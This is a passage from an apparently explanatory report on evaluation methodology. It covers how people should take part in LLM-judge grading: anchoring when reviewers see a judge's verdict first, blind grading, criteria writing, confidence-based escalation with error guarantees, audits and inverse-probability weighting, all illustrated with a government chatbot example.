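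The evidence covers only three tasks in English and models of up to 70 billion parameters, none among the strongest available in late 2026. Each text had about six ratings, so a group's ratings of one text came from very few people. A newer judge might do better, but the agency could find out only by collecting ratings from the group itself. With a random sample of those ratings, it can use PPI++ to correct the prompted judge's average, so that the group's own members determine the result.

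### Questions that a vote cannot settle

All of these rules assume that people are entitled to differ. They are when the question is whether an answer is acceptable or a joke is insulting, but not when it is the date of a deadline. If the regulations set the deadline at 31 March and the chatbot gives it as 30 April, the answer is wrong even if every group of citizens finds it acceptable, and weighting the groups differently wouldn't correct it.

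Agreement between groups of raters isn't evidence of accuracy either. In the study of persuasive dialogue, people of different ages, genders and politics largely agreed about which models were persuasive, but every group's ranking differed substantially from one based on the logical quality of the arguments.

Many labels mix the two kinds of question. In DICES, a conversation counted as unsafe for a rater who answered "yes" to any of 16 questions, on topics from hatred against a group to demonstrably false theories. An evaluator who combines these into one vote lets popular opinion decide whether a theory is false, or lets a fact-checker decide what a community should find hateful. It is better to ask the questions separately and have people vote on an answer's other qualities only if it is factually accurate.

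People can still reasonably disagree about which facts an answer should contain. The agency can ask citizens whether advice about eligibility should include the deadline, but it has to take the date itself from the regulations.

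## What people should do in a grading pipeline

An official who knows the regulations can correct a judge's verdicts, grade answers independently, or write down what a good answer must contain. The choice matters most for long answers. Suppose the agency's staff ask an AI research assistant why people who qualify for the scheme don't apply, and it writes a 2,000-word report. To compare five versions of the assistant on 40 such questions, the agency has to grade 200 reports, and an official needs about 20 minutes to read each one carefully.

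Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, distinguishes three ways to divide this work:

- *Review.* The judge grades each report, and an official sees the verdict and corrects it if it seems wrong.
- *Blind grading.* Officials grade a sample of reports without seeing the judge's verdicts.
- *Criteria writing.* Officials write down what a good report must contain, and the judge only checks whether each report contains it.

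### Reviewing the judge's verdicts

People who review an automated grader's verdict see it before they have formed their own opinion, which can anchor their judgment. Review otherwise seems to take little effort, because people act only when they find a mistake.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with mock criminal cases. In the first experiment, 150 people each read three cases with witness statements and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They also saw an assessment of each case from a supposed AI system, and in one case it contradicted the statements. Half gave their own rating before seeing the assessment, and half gave it afterwards.

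When the AI was wrong, 66% of those who judged first gave the verdict that the statements supported, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's assessment. In the second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence, those who judged first gave an average rating of 18, compared with 28 for those who had already seen the wrong assessment. Correct assessments helped less than wrong ones hurt. Seeing a correct assessment first improved accuracy in the first experiment but had no significant benefit in the second, which was larger.

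When the first experiment asked 150 people to confirm or change the AI's wrong assessment, only 25 ended up agreeing with it. Another 67 chose "medium", a compromise between the evidence and the AI's assessment. University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* therefore overstates the result when it cites the experiments as evidence that this sequence usually leads to blind agreement.

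Judging first did not protect the final decision either. After seeing the wrong assessment, only 43% of the people who had judged first gave the right verdict, compared with 34% of the other group, a difference that chance could explain. So if the agency asks officials for a verdict before they see the judge's, it should use their first answer as the label.

The participants were laypeople judging invented crimes, so the percentages may not carry over to officials reading reports, who may defer more. Agudo and colleagues cite a finding that Catalan officials disagreed only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Yet only about two in ten of the prisoners it classed as high-risk reoffended. Those figures don't prove that officials accepted its predictions without scrutiny, because the tool may have been right about most of the other prisoners.

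Reviewers may be no more likely to correct an algorithm's large errors than its smaller ones. In *Putting a human in the loop*, people adjusted 64% of recommendations when the error was smaller and 60% when it was large, and they made smaller adjustments to the large errors. Warnings may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings reduced the bias people picked up from an AI, although the participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task.

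### What review does to the labels

The crowdworker study by Schroeder and colleagues, presented at an ACL conference, shows how asking people to review a model's suggested labels can distort an evaluation. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines, choosing from 20 themes, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. The crowd chose 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels when it worked without seeing them, while other people who saw the suggestions chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the interface presented them. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference.

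People who saw GPT-4's suggestions felt more confident, but they did no better on simple questions that checked whether they understood the task. They took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 without the suggestions. An extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful may explain the extra time.

The researchers then tested GPT-4 against both sets of human labels using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses correct labels or adds wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Conclusions about the conversations could change too. The unaided crowd found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts, while people with suggestions found it in 19.

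Some suggestions may have reminded people of themes they had overlooked. The study has no separate set of correct labels, so it can't show how many of the changes were improvements. Still, its results show that agreement among reviewers is poor protection against the influence of the suggestions. The five people unanimously chose 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided, but 38% when the interface had already highlighted them.

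The agency's original judge passed 12 bad answers and failed 6 good ones out of 100. If reviewers see its verdicts and correct only half of each kind of mistake, their labels contain 63 passes, although only 60 answers are good. The judge then appears to agree with people on 91% of answers instead of 82%, and PPI subtracts three points from its pass rate instead of six. If the agency also puts the reviewed labels into the judge's prompt as examples, half of the judge's mistakes will be labeled as correct there. In the Hindustan Times, Tallam therefore advises buyers of AI systems to ask whether reviewers saw a model's suggestions.

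Having a second judge do the reviewing creates a similar problem, because it can be swayed by the label it is reviewing. In August 2026, Kapetanovic and colleagues reported a test on 441 business messages that people had sorted into three compliance categories. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those mistakes when the earlier label was hidden, but only 11.3% when the prompt included it. For the other 219 messages, the researchers put a wrong label in the prompt. GPT-4.1 had labelled 167 of these correctly without it, but switched to the wrong label on 17 of those 167 after seeing it.

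The safest course is to leave earlier verdicts out of the prompt, because telling a model to disregard them doesn't always work. Such an instruction prevented the overall loss of accuracy on the 219 messages, but a similar one didn't help when GPT-4.1 scored a summary. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step increased the earlier verdict's effect on the score.

### Grading blind

Blind labels are independent of the judge, as the statistical corrections require. But a single score for a long report is hard to give and to interpret. A report that scores 6 out of 10 could be thorough but contain two false claims, or be accurate but miss the main reason people don't apply. Dietz calls this *black-box labelling*.

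People seem to agree less on overall verdicts than on narrower ones. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that people comparing chatbot answers on MT-Bench agreed 83% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.48. In the study by Han and colleagues, experts compared answers with a reference and gave full, half or no credit, and alpha was 0.79. The tasks and the people also differed, so the type of verdict may not explain the whole gap.

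Trained people can grade long work consistently. In *BizSage* (2026), five annotators with doctoral-level training in economics or business scored 100 pieces of AI-written business research on a detailed rubric, without knowing which system had produced them. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of how closely raters' scores match, was above 0.70 on every dimension. *BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal reasoning, used three blind reviewers for each solution and separately reported a fourth review by a creator who was not blind. On 30 human-written solutions, the automated judge's scores correlated at 0.76 with the average human score but typically differed from it by about 11 points.

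The standard can also change during grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call this *criteria drift*. They watched nine professionals build automatic checks for a model that extracted names from 100 tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they also learned which criteria they wanted by grading.

Participants' criteria drifted when they added one for a new kind of error or reinterpreted one they already had. Two participants first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most items were proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output just to stay consistent with earlier grades. Three found it hard to keep every criterion in mind while giving a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

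This was a small study of short outputs, and a 2,000-word report can contain more that a grader didn't expect. Suppose that halfway through grading, an official starts failing reports that lack sources, and the new rule changes the verdict on 20 reports in 100. If the official grades all of version A's reports before version B's, A's pass rate will be 20 percentage points higher even if the two versions are equally good. Grading in random order spreads the change over both versions, so it no longer favours either, but the labels still follow two different standards.

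The agency can limit drift by having officials grade about 20 reports as practice, agree on a written standard, and then grade a new random sample. One participant in the study suggested looking at 20 examples before choosing criteria. Shankar and colleagues argue that nobody can fully settle the criteria before seeing outputs, so some drift will remain.

### Writing the criteria

Criteria writing uses what people learn from reading outputs without asking them for an overall score. A *nugget* is one piece of information that a good answer should contain, or one that it should avoid. Evaluators of search systems have used nuggets for about two decades, but people had to check each answer for each nugget by hand. Dietz's tool gives that checking to a model. For the report on why people don't apply, the procedure would run as follows:

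1. An official reads several reports in random order, with the versions' names hidden. The official highlights a useful passage or writes a note, such as "people miss the deadline".
2. The official marks the point as a *must-have*, a *should-have* or something to *avoid*.
3. A model turns the passage and note into a question that makes sense on its own, such as "How do missed deadlines reduce applications to the scheme?" The official can edit it. The model must not add points of its own.
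4. The model shows which reports answer the question, quotes the relevant passages and grades them from 1 (touches on the topic) to 5 (covers it fully). If nearly every report matches, or a report that clearly makes the point doesn't, the official changes the wording.
5. The model checks every report on that topic against the finished list and records its evidence.
6. The official inspects the resulting ranking, checks that low-ranked reports really lack the information, and adjusts the weights if necessary.

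The official acts before the model whenever the list could gain a new criterion, so the official has no model verdict to confirm. The last step has a different risk. An official who dislikes a ranking could adjust the weights until a favourite wins, so the names should stay hidden until the weights are final.

The agency should fail any report that lacks a must-have nugget and use points only to rank the rest. Points alone can rank such a report above one that has every must-have. Suppose a list has four must-haves worth two points each and four should-haves worth one each, for a maximum of 12. A report with only the must-haves scores 8, or 67%. A report that omits the missed deadline, a must-have, but includes everything else scores 10, or 83%, even though it is unacceptable under Dietz's definition.

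Dietz describes a prototype and reports no measurements, so the evidence for this division of labour comes from related work. *PULSAR* (2026), a study of document search, had three experts check answers to 15 questions against 64 required facts. The experts agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.89) on which facts each answer contained.

AI judges are less reliable at this kind of checking. For *JoyFrontBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that build web pages, two people independently applied 726 pass-or-fail criteria to 30 problems, and a third settled their disagreements. The AI judge matched the final human label on 83% of the criteria and the human verdict on 13 of 15 whole comparisons (87%), so there is no sign that narrow criteria made its individual verdicts more accurate.

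When an evaluator adds up a judge's verdicts on individual criteria, some of the errors cancel. With about 24 criteria per problem, independent errors in both directions would make the measured share of criteria met wrong by about 8 percentage points. If all the errors were lenient, that share would be about 17 points too high, so people still need to check a random sample of the matches without seeing the judge's verdicts.

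### Reference answers

Human-written reference answers are another way to give the judge knowledge it lacks. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had people mark models' answers to finance questions and general chatbot questions as correct, incorrect or "not sure". Judges did poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves, and they agreed more with the human labels when given correct references written by people. With human-written references, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with people more often than the much stronger GPT-4o did with model-written references.

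Reference answers work best when a question has one correct answer. Two good reports on why people don't apply could be organised differently and emphasise different causes, so a judge that used one as the reference for grading the other might penalise differences that don't matter. A list of nuggets separates the points a report needs from the way one author presented them.

### Physicians' criteria in HealthBench

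OpenAI's HealthBench uses written criteria on a much larger scale. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed its 5,000 health conversations with 262 physicians from 60 countries. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 physician-written criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. *TheraAgent* (2026) explains that an answer's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum possible.

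GPT-4.1 checks the answers against the criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the model agreed with physicians about as much as physicians agreed with one another. That agreement is about whether an answer meets the criteria, and it doesn't show that the criteria include everything a patient needs.

Models can't easily take over the physicians' part. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) used HealthBench and two other datasets to test a way to clarify criteria without human labels. Clarification made the judges agree more with one another, but not more with people.

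In 2026 OpenAI released a successor, *HealthBench Professional*, which covers advice on patient care, medical writing and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations as well as the criteria. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) reports that at least three physicians reviewed every example over three rounds. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and 59.0 inside OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians. Physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7.

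The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* points out that OpenAI built the benchmark, and that how it did so may account for some of the 11-point gain. The physicians' low score is also ambiguous, because the models' answers may be better or the criteria may reward details that a physician would reasonably leave out. Having other physicians compare the answers blind, without the criteria, would help distinguish between these explanations.

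### Merits and faults that nobody listed

The main objection to fixed criteria is that nobody can list everything in advance. One version of the research assistant might discover that eligible people fear losing another benefit if they apply. If no official has listed that cause, the best finding in any of the reports earns no credit. Dietz and colleagues raise a similar concern that standards set by models can penalise unusual but valid answers.

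A checklist can just as easily miss faults that nobody foresaw. A report could include every required point and also invent a survey. Where the experts in *PULSAR* disagreed with the judge, they penalised the system's invented claims more heavily than the judge did. The Remote Labor Index team's checklists also missed unforeseen faults.

Dietz's procedure partly answers the objection. Officials choose the points while reading real reports, so they can reward a finding they hadn't expected. But they can't highlight a cause that every report omits, so they should write down what they expect a good report to contain before opening any. They also have to read some reports from each new version, or any findings new to that version will earn no credit.

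General criteria can catch some unforeseen faults. Requiring a supporting source for every factual claim would penalise the invented survey even if nobody had predicted it. The judge must then open the sources, because a plausible citation may not support the claim.

A list is also easier to revise than a set of overall grades. If an official adds the fear of losing another benefit, the model has to recheck only the five reports on that question, whereas officials who change their standard during blind grading may have to reread everything they have already graded. Previewing a nugget's effect shows only how the current wording matches the current reports, so an official can still change their mind later, although Dietz claims that the preview prevents criteria drift. With a list, that change is visible and the agency can apply it to every version. However, developers can tailor their output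 to a published list, as they could with the leaked facts in the search experiment.

Blind grading can test whether the list is complete. The agency could have officials give each of 60 randomly chosen reports an overall grade, without seeing the nuggets or the judge's scores. If a report scores well on the list but the officials reject it, their reasons may reveal a missing criterion. The agency would need another sample to test the revised list.

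### Where the hours go

Reading all 200 reports once takes about 67 hours. Review saves time only if officials read less carefully, and then they are more likely to miss mistakes. Grading a random 60 reports blind takes 20 hours. If an official needs an hour to read some reports on a question and write its nuggets, all 40 questions take 40 hours. The agency can reuse the nuggets when it tests more versions on the same questions, but writing them is a poor way to monitor live traffic, where every question may be new.

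To compare the five versions, the agency should therefore write criteria and grade the 60 reports blind as a check, which would take about 60 hours. Review is better for correcting individual verdicts before someone acts on them than for measuring how good the judge is.

| | Human time | Independence from the judge | Coverage | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 67 hours if officials read all 200 reports properly | Low, because officials see the verdict first | Every report that an official reviews | Officials move towards the judge's mistakes, and the judge then looks more accurate |
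| Blind grading | 20 hours for 60 reports | High, if officials see no AI verdicts | Any quality an official notices, but only in the sample | Standards differ between officials and drift, and one score hides its reasons |
| Criteria writing | 40 hours for 40 questions, plus checks of the matching | High for the choice of criteria, lower for the matching | Every report, but only the listed points | The list omits a merit or fault, or the judge matches it wrongly |

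## Sending uncertain cases to people

The chatbot answers citizens directly, so the agency also wants to stop bad answers before anyone acts on them. Officials can't read every answer, but they can read the ones where the judge's confidence is lowest. *Escalation* means passing an item to a stronger judge or a person when the first judge's confidence is low. It requires a confidence value for each verdict and a threshold below which the agency won't rely on the judge.

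### Setting the threshold

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, showed how to choose a threshold so that accepted verdicts match human ones at a rate fixed in advance. The procedure has four steps:

1. Obtain a confidence value between 0 and 1 for each verdict. Their method, *simulated annotators*, gives the judge a few examples of one person's labels, asks for that person's likely verdict, repeats this for up to five people and averages the probabilities.
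2. Have people label a random calibration set, usually 500 items in their tests.
3. Start with a very high threshold and lower it in steps. At each step, count the judge's errors among the calibration items above the threshold and calculate an upper limit for the true error rate. Stop before that limit exceeds the target.
4. Accept new verdicts above the threshold and pass the rest on.

Suppose the agency tolerates errors in 15% of accepted verdicts and wants to be 90% sure of meeting that target.

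| Threshold | Calibration items above it | Judge's errors | Observed error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 18 | 9.0% | 12.2% |
| 0.8 | 300 | 36 | 12.0% | 14.8% |
| 0.7 | 350 | 47 | 13.4% | 16.1% |

The agency chooses 0.8, and the judge should then settle about 60% of new answers. At 0.7 the observed rate is still below 15%, but the true rate could easily be higher.

An evaluator can also chain several judges, starting with the cheapest. The evaluator calibrates a separate threshold for each later judge on the items that earlier judges left undecided, and divides the 10% risk of missing the target among the judges.

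### What the guarantee covers

With these settings, a randomly drawn calibration set has at least a 90% chance of giving a threshold at which accepted verdicts match the human label at least 85% of the time. Jung and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random splits of Chatbot Arena votes, using a chain of Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4. The chain met the 85% target in 91% of the splits. It accepted 63% of the comparisons, and GPT-4 supplied only 17.5% of the accepted verdicts. When they set GPT-4's threshold by the observed error rate, without an upper limit, GPT-4 met the target in only 54% of splits.

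The savings depend on the settings. With an 80% target and one simulated annotator, the chain accepted 78% of comparisons at about a fifth of the cost of running GPT-4 on every comparison. A chain without GPT-4 accepted 68% at about an eighth of the cost. But with an 85% target and five simulated annotators, the chain cost 2.8 times as much as running GPT-4 once on each comparison.

None of these figures includes human verdicts, because the last judge abstained instead of passing cases to a person. At 63% coverage, about 370 of every 1,000 comparisons would still need a human verdict, and up to 95 of the 630 accepted verdicts could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

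The guarantee requires the calibration items to come from the same source as the new ones. It also covers only the average over accepted items, so a judge could be right on 95% of eligibility questions and 50% of deadline questions and still meet the target. To test the same-source requirement, the researchers calibrated on answers from one set of models and tested on answers from others. The chain still met its targets in more than 90% of splits, although coverage at the 85% target fell to 55%. This is reassuring for an ordinary change of chatbot, but it is weaker evidence about a chatbot that developers have optimised against the judge, because that chatbot may produce bad answers that the judge passes with high confidence.

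Escalation also works poorly when more confident judgments aren't more accurate. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) reran the method with two newer chains of judges and an 85% agreement target. On Chatbot Arena, one chain met the target in 90% of runs and the other in 74%. On HH-RLHF, a set of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, they met it in only 47% and 37% of runs. Some of these failures may be due to chance in the test samples, since a run counted as a success only if the observed agreement reached 85%. Training a small network to estimate confidence raised the HH-RLHF figures to 52% and 43%, but required about 3,000 extra examples per dataset.

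### Newer methods and stricter targets

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) presents each pair of answers to the judge in both orders and averages the two probabilities. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first gets an average near 50%, which counts as low confidence. This removes one source of confident mistakes, but a judge that prefers longer answers in either order will still appear confident.

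The tests also show that an evaluator shouldn't rely only on a judge's stated confidence. For four open-weight judges on three benchmarks, a correct verdict had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one only 45% to 50% of the time, no better than chance. When the averaged probabilities were used instead, the correct verdict scored higher 69% to 82% of the time.

The calibration rule in SCOPE is looser than the one in *Trust or Escalate*. With a 10% target and 300 accepted calibration items, it allows 29 errors, while the older rule allows about 22 at 90% certainty. However, SCOPE controls the error rate only on average over many calibration sets, so an agency that calibrates once could easily end up somewhat above its target. At the 10% target, the judges accepted between 25% and 98% of comparisons, depending on the model and benchmark.

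For factual questions, a judge can look for evidence before a case goes to a person. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (August 2026), Badshah, Emami and Sajjad let a judge search the web and try again when its first verdict was too uncertain, with a second threshold for the new verdict. At a 20% error target, searching raised one small judge's coverage, the share of its verdicts that could be accepted, from 7% to 82% on questions from Google users. The next table shows coverage for a 14-billion-parameter judge on two sets of questions.

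| Error target | TriviaQA (trivia) | HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 2% |
| 10% | 78% | 26% |
| 15% | 98% | 64% |
| 20% | 100% | 86% |

A strict target therefore leaves nearly all the hard questions to people. Another model produced the correct labels in these results by comparing answers with references, so the error rates measure disagreement with that model. Stronger judges should accept more.

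A judge can also reduce the work people do on each case it escalates. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) describes a judge that first narrows several answers to a shortlist that probably contains the one people prefer. The judge then selects an answer from the shortlist if it can certify the choice. Otherwise it escalates the case, and a person would have fewer answers to compare.

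### Which items deserve a person's time

An evaluator can send people the items on which its confidence is low, several judges disagree, or a human label would help most.

Disagreement among AI judges is easy to measure, but having people review every case where the judges disagree can create too much work and still miss errors. Kohli's nine judges disagreed on 68% of the sentence pairs in one task, and all nine were wrong on some of the rest.

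Confidence has a different weakness, because items on which a judge has low confidence often divide people too. In *Trust or Escalate*, an average of 90% of raters sided with the majority on comparisons the chain accepted, compared with 82% on those it passed over. A single person's label is therefore less reliable on the escalated items, and the agency may need several people to label each one.

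Routing by predicted benefit compares the expected accuracy of a person with that of the judge. If the judge and a single rater each have a 60% chance of matching the majority view on the comment about the application form, replacing the judge's verdict with the rater's doesn't improve expected accuracy. On an answer about a deadline, the judge might be 90% likely to be right and an official with the regulations 99%. Benefit routing would send the deadline answer to a person first, whereas confidence routing would start with the comment. The agency could also give more weight to mistakes that would cost citizens money.

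Miranda and colleagues study how to learn such a division of labour in *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), which introduced the MultiPref dataset. A learned router needs past items with both human and model labels, and its predictions depend on who supplied the human labels. Jha suspects that the choice of rater pool affects routers, but tested only judges. Sending closely matched answers to experts wouldn't solve this, because the majority labels of experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref differed about as often when the models were closely matched (48% of comparisons) as when they were far apart in quality (51%).

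### Sixty-four errors that reach no person

Suppose the judge grades 1,000 answers and is confident about 800 of them. Officials grade the other 200 without seeing the judge's verdicts. If 8% of the judge's confident verdicts are wrong, the system meets a 10% error target, but no person reviews the 64 wrong verdicts.

Those errors may have a common cause. For example, the chatbot might give last year's deadline in 40 answers, and the judge's training data might be equally out of date. The judge would then pass all 40 with high confidence, and adjusting the threshold would barely help. A second judge trained on similar text might make the same mistake.

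The agency can find such errors by having officials grade a random 100 of the 800 confident answers. They should find about eight errors, five of them probably about the deadline. The agency could then search the other answers for the wrong date. The audit gives only a rough estimate of the total, since eight errors in 100 could mean anywhere from about 30 to 120 in the 800.

Repeated audits can also detect a change in the error rate. Suppose a new version of the chatbot doubles the error rate among confident verdicts to 16%. The number of escalated answers might stay at 200, which would give the agency no warning. If the agency audits 100 confident answers each week and investigates whenever it finds 14 or more errors, it has about a 75% chance each week of detecting the doubling. If the rate is still 8%, it has about a 3% chance each week of investigating needlessly.

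### Correcting for the choice of cases

Escalation produces many human labels, and the agency may be tempted to reuse them to estimate the chatbot's quality. Suppose the 1,000 answers divide as follows:

| | Answers | Judge's errors | Good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge confident | 800 | 64 (8%) | 600 (75%) |
| Judge unsure | 200 | 60 (30%) | 100 (50%) |
| All | 1,000 | 124 (12.4%) | 700 (70%) |

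If the agency looked only at the 200 escalated answers, it would conclude that the judge is wrong 30% of the time and that the chatbot is right only half the time. Labeling more escalated answers would make the agency more confident in both wrong estimates. Choi and colleagues derive bounds on what one can conclude from such labels without further assumptions. The agency knows that 100 of the 200 answers are good and knows nothing about the other 800, so the chatbot's true score could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

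Pooling the 100 audited answers with the escalated ones would still give too low a share of good answers, 58%, because hard cases make up two thirds of the labels. *Inverse-probability weighting* corrects this by dividing each label by the item's chance of selection. Every escalated answer was certain to get a label, so it counts once. An answer that wasn't escalated had a 1 in 8 chance of being audited, so each audited one counts eight times. The estimated number of good answers is then 100 + 8 × 75 = 700, and the estimated number of judge errors is 60 + 8 × 8 = 124, both correct.

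The weighting works because the agency itself set each item's chance of selection. It fails if some items have no chance of selection, as in escalation without an audit, because no weight can make up for missing labels.

*Active inference* uses the same repair but lets the chance of selection vary from item to item. It also uses the judge's scores, as Kim does in the two-stage design:

estimate = judge's average on all items + (sum over labelled items of (human label − judge's score) / chance of selection) / number of items

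For a given labelling budget, the estimate is most precise when each item's chance of getting a human label is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that item. For pass-or-fail verdicts, an answer with a 36% chance of a wrong verdict should be three times as likely to get a label as one with a 4% chance.

That rule depends on the judge's confidence being roughly right. If it is much too high, the agency might label only 1% of the 800 confident answers, or eight of them. There is about an even chance that those eight contain no errors, in which case the estimate misses all 64 errors among the 800. If the eight contain one error, it counts as 100. Giving every item a minimum chance of selection prevents such extremes.

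### What 300 labels can do

The best way to use the 300 labels depends on the purpose. The table gives the standard error of the judge's estimated error rate and the number of wrong verdicts that officials would correct in the process.

| Answers labelled | Standard error | Verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 unsure, 100 confident | 2.0 points | 68 |
| 300 at random | 1.6 points | 37 |
| 89 unsure, 211 confident | 1.5 points | 44 |

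Escalation with an audit corrects the most verdicts but gives the least precise estimate, because it uses two thirds of the labels on a fifth of the answers. The split in the last row gives the most precise estimate. It labels 45% of unsure answers and 26% of confident ones, but it is only as precise as a simple random sample with 34 more labels.

Choi and colleagues found a similarly modest gain with real models in October 2026. They grouped each model's answers to MMLU-Pro questions by the confidence it reported in them, then drew random samples from every group. With 200 labels, sampling in proportion to group size estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy with a typical error of 2.5 points. A simple random sample of the same size would have an error of about 2.8 points and would need about 50 more labels to match the grouped sample. Taking equal numbers from each group gave an error of 4.6 points,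 because most of GPT-5.5's answers fell into a few groups. Grouping can help even when the reported confidence is inaccurate, as long as it separates better answers from worse ones.

The study's break-even prices, above which a judge with the Rogan–Gladen correction saves money, come from comparing variances. Let *V* be the variance of a single direct label, and let *A* and *D* be the variances that one calibration label and one verdict contribute after the correction. Then

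break-even price of a human label = price of a verdict × D / (√V − √A)²

Only six pairings on MMLU-Pro had such a price, and in four of them it was under $1. The lowest was for GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, where the judge cut the number of labels by about 31%. No price is high enough if *A* is at least as large as *V*, as with the agency's original judge, which has an *A* of 0.37 and a *V* of 0.24.

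Even the six favourable cases are idealised, because the calculation assumes that evaluators can pick the best mix of right and wrong answers for calibration without extra work. GPT-5.5 is right about 80% of the time, so finding 50 of its wrong answers would take more than 250 labels. The break-even prices also don't apply to PPI++.

### When to label at random

Simple random labelling is better when the agency wants an average score and doesn't need to correct individual verdicts. It loses little precision, needs no weights and still works if the judge's confidence turns out to be meaningless. The labels are also easy to reuse for questions that come up later, such as whether the chatbot does worse on one scheme than another.

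Targeted sampling is worthwhile when errors are concentrated in a small group of items that the agency can identify in advance. Even then, the saving may be small, as Kim calculated, and a small pilot may not reveal which group needs more labels.

Random labelling is also safer for comparing two versions of the chatbot. If one version's answers sound more assured, the judge may be more confident about them and escalate fewer. Officials would then correct more of the judge's mistakes on the other version, so the final verdicts would not be comparable. The agency can still escalate uncertain answers before citizens see them, but it should compare the versions using a separate random sample from each.
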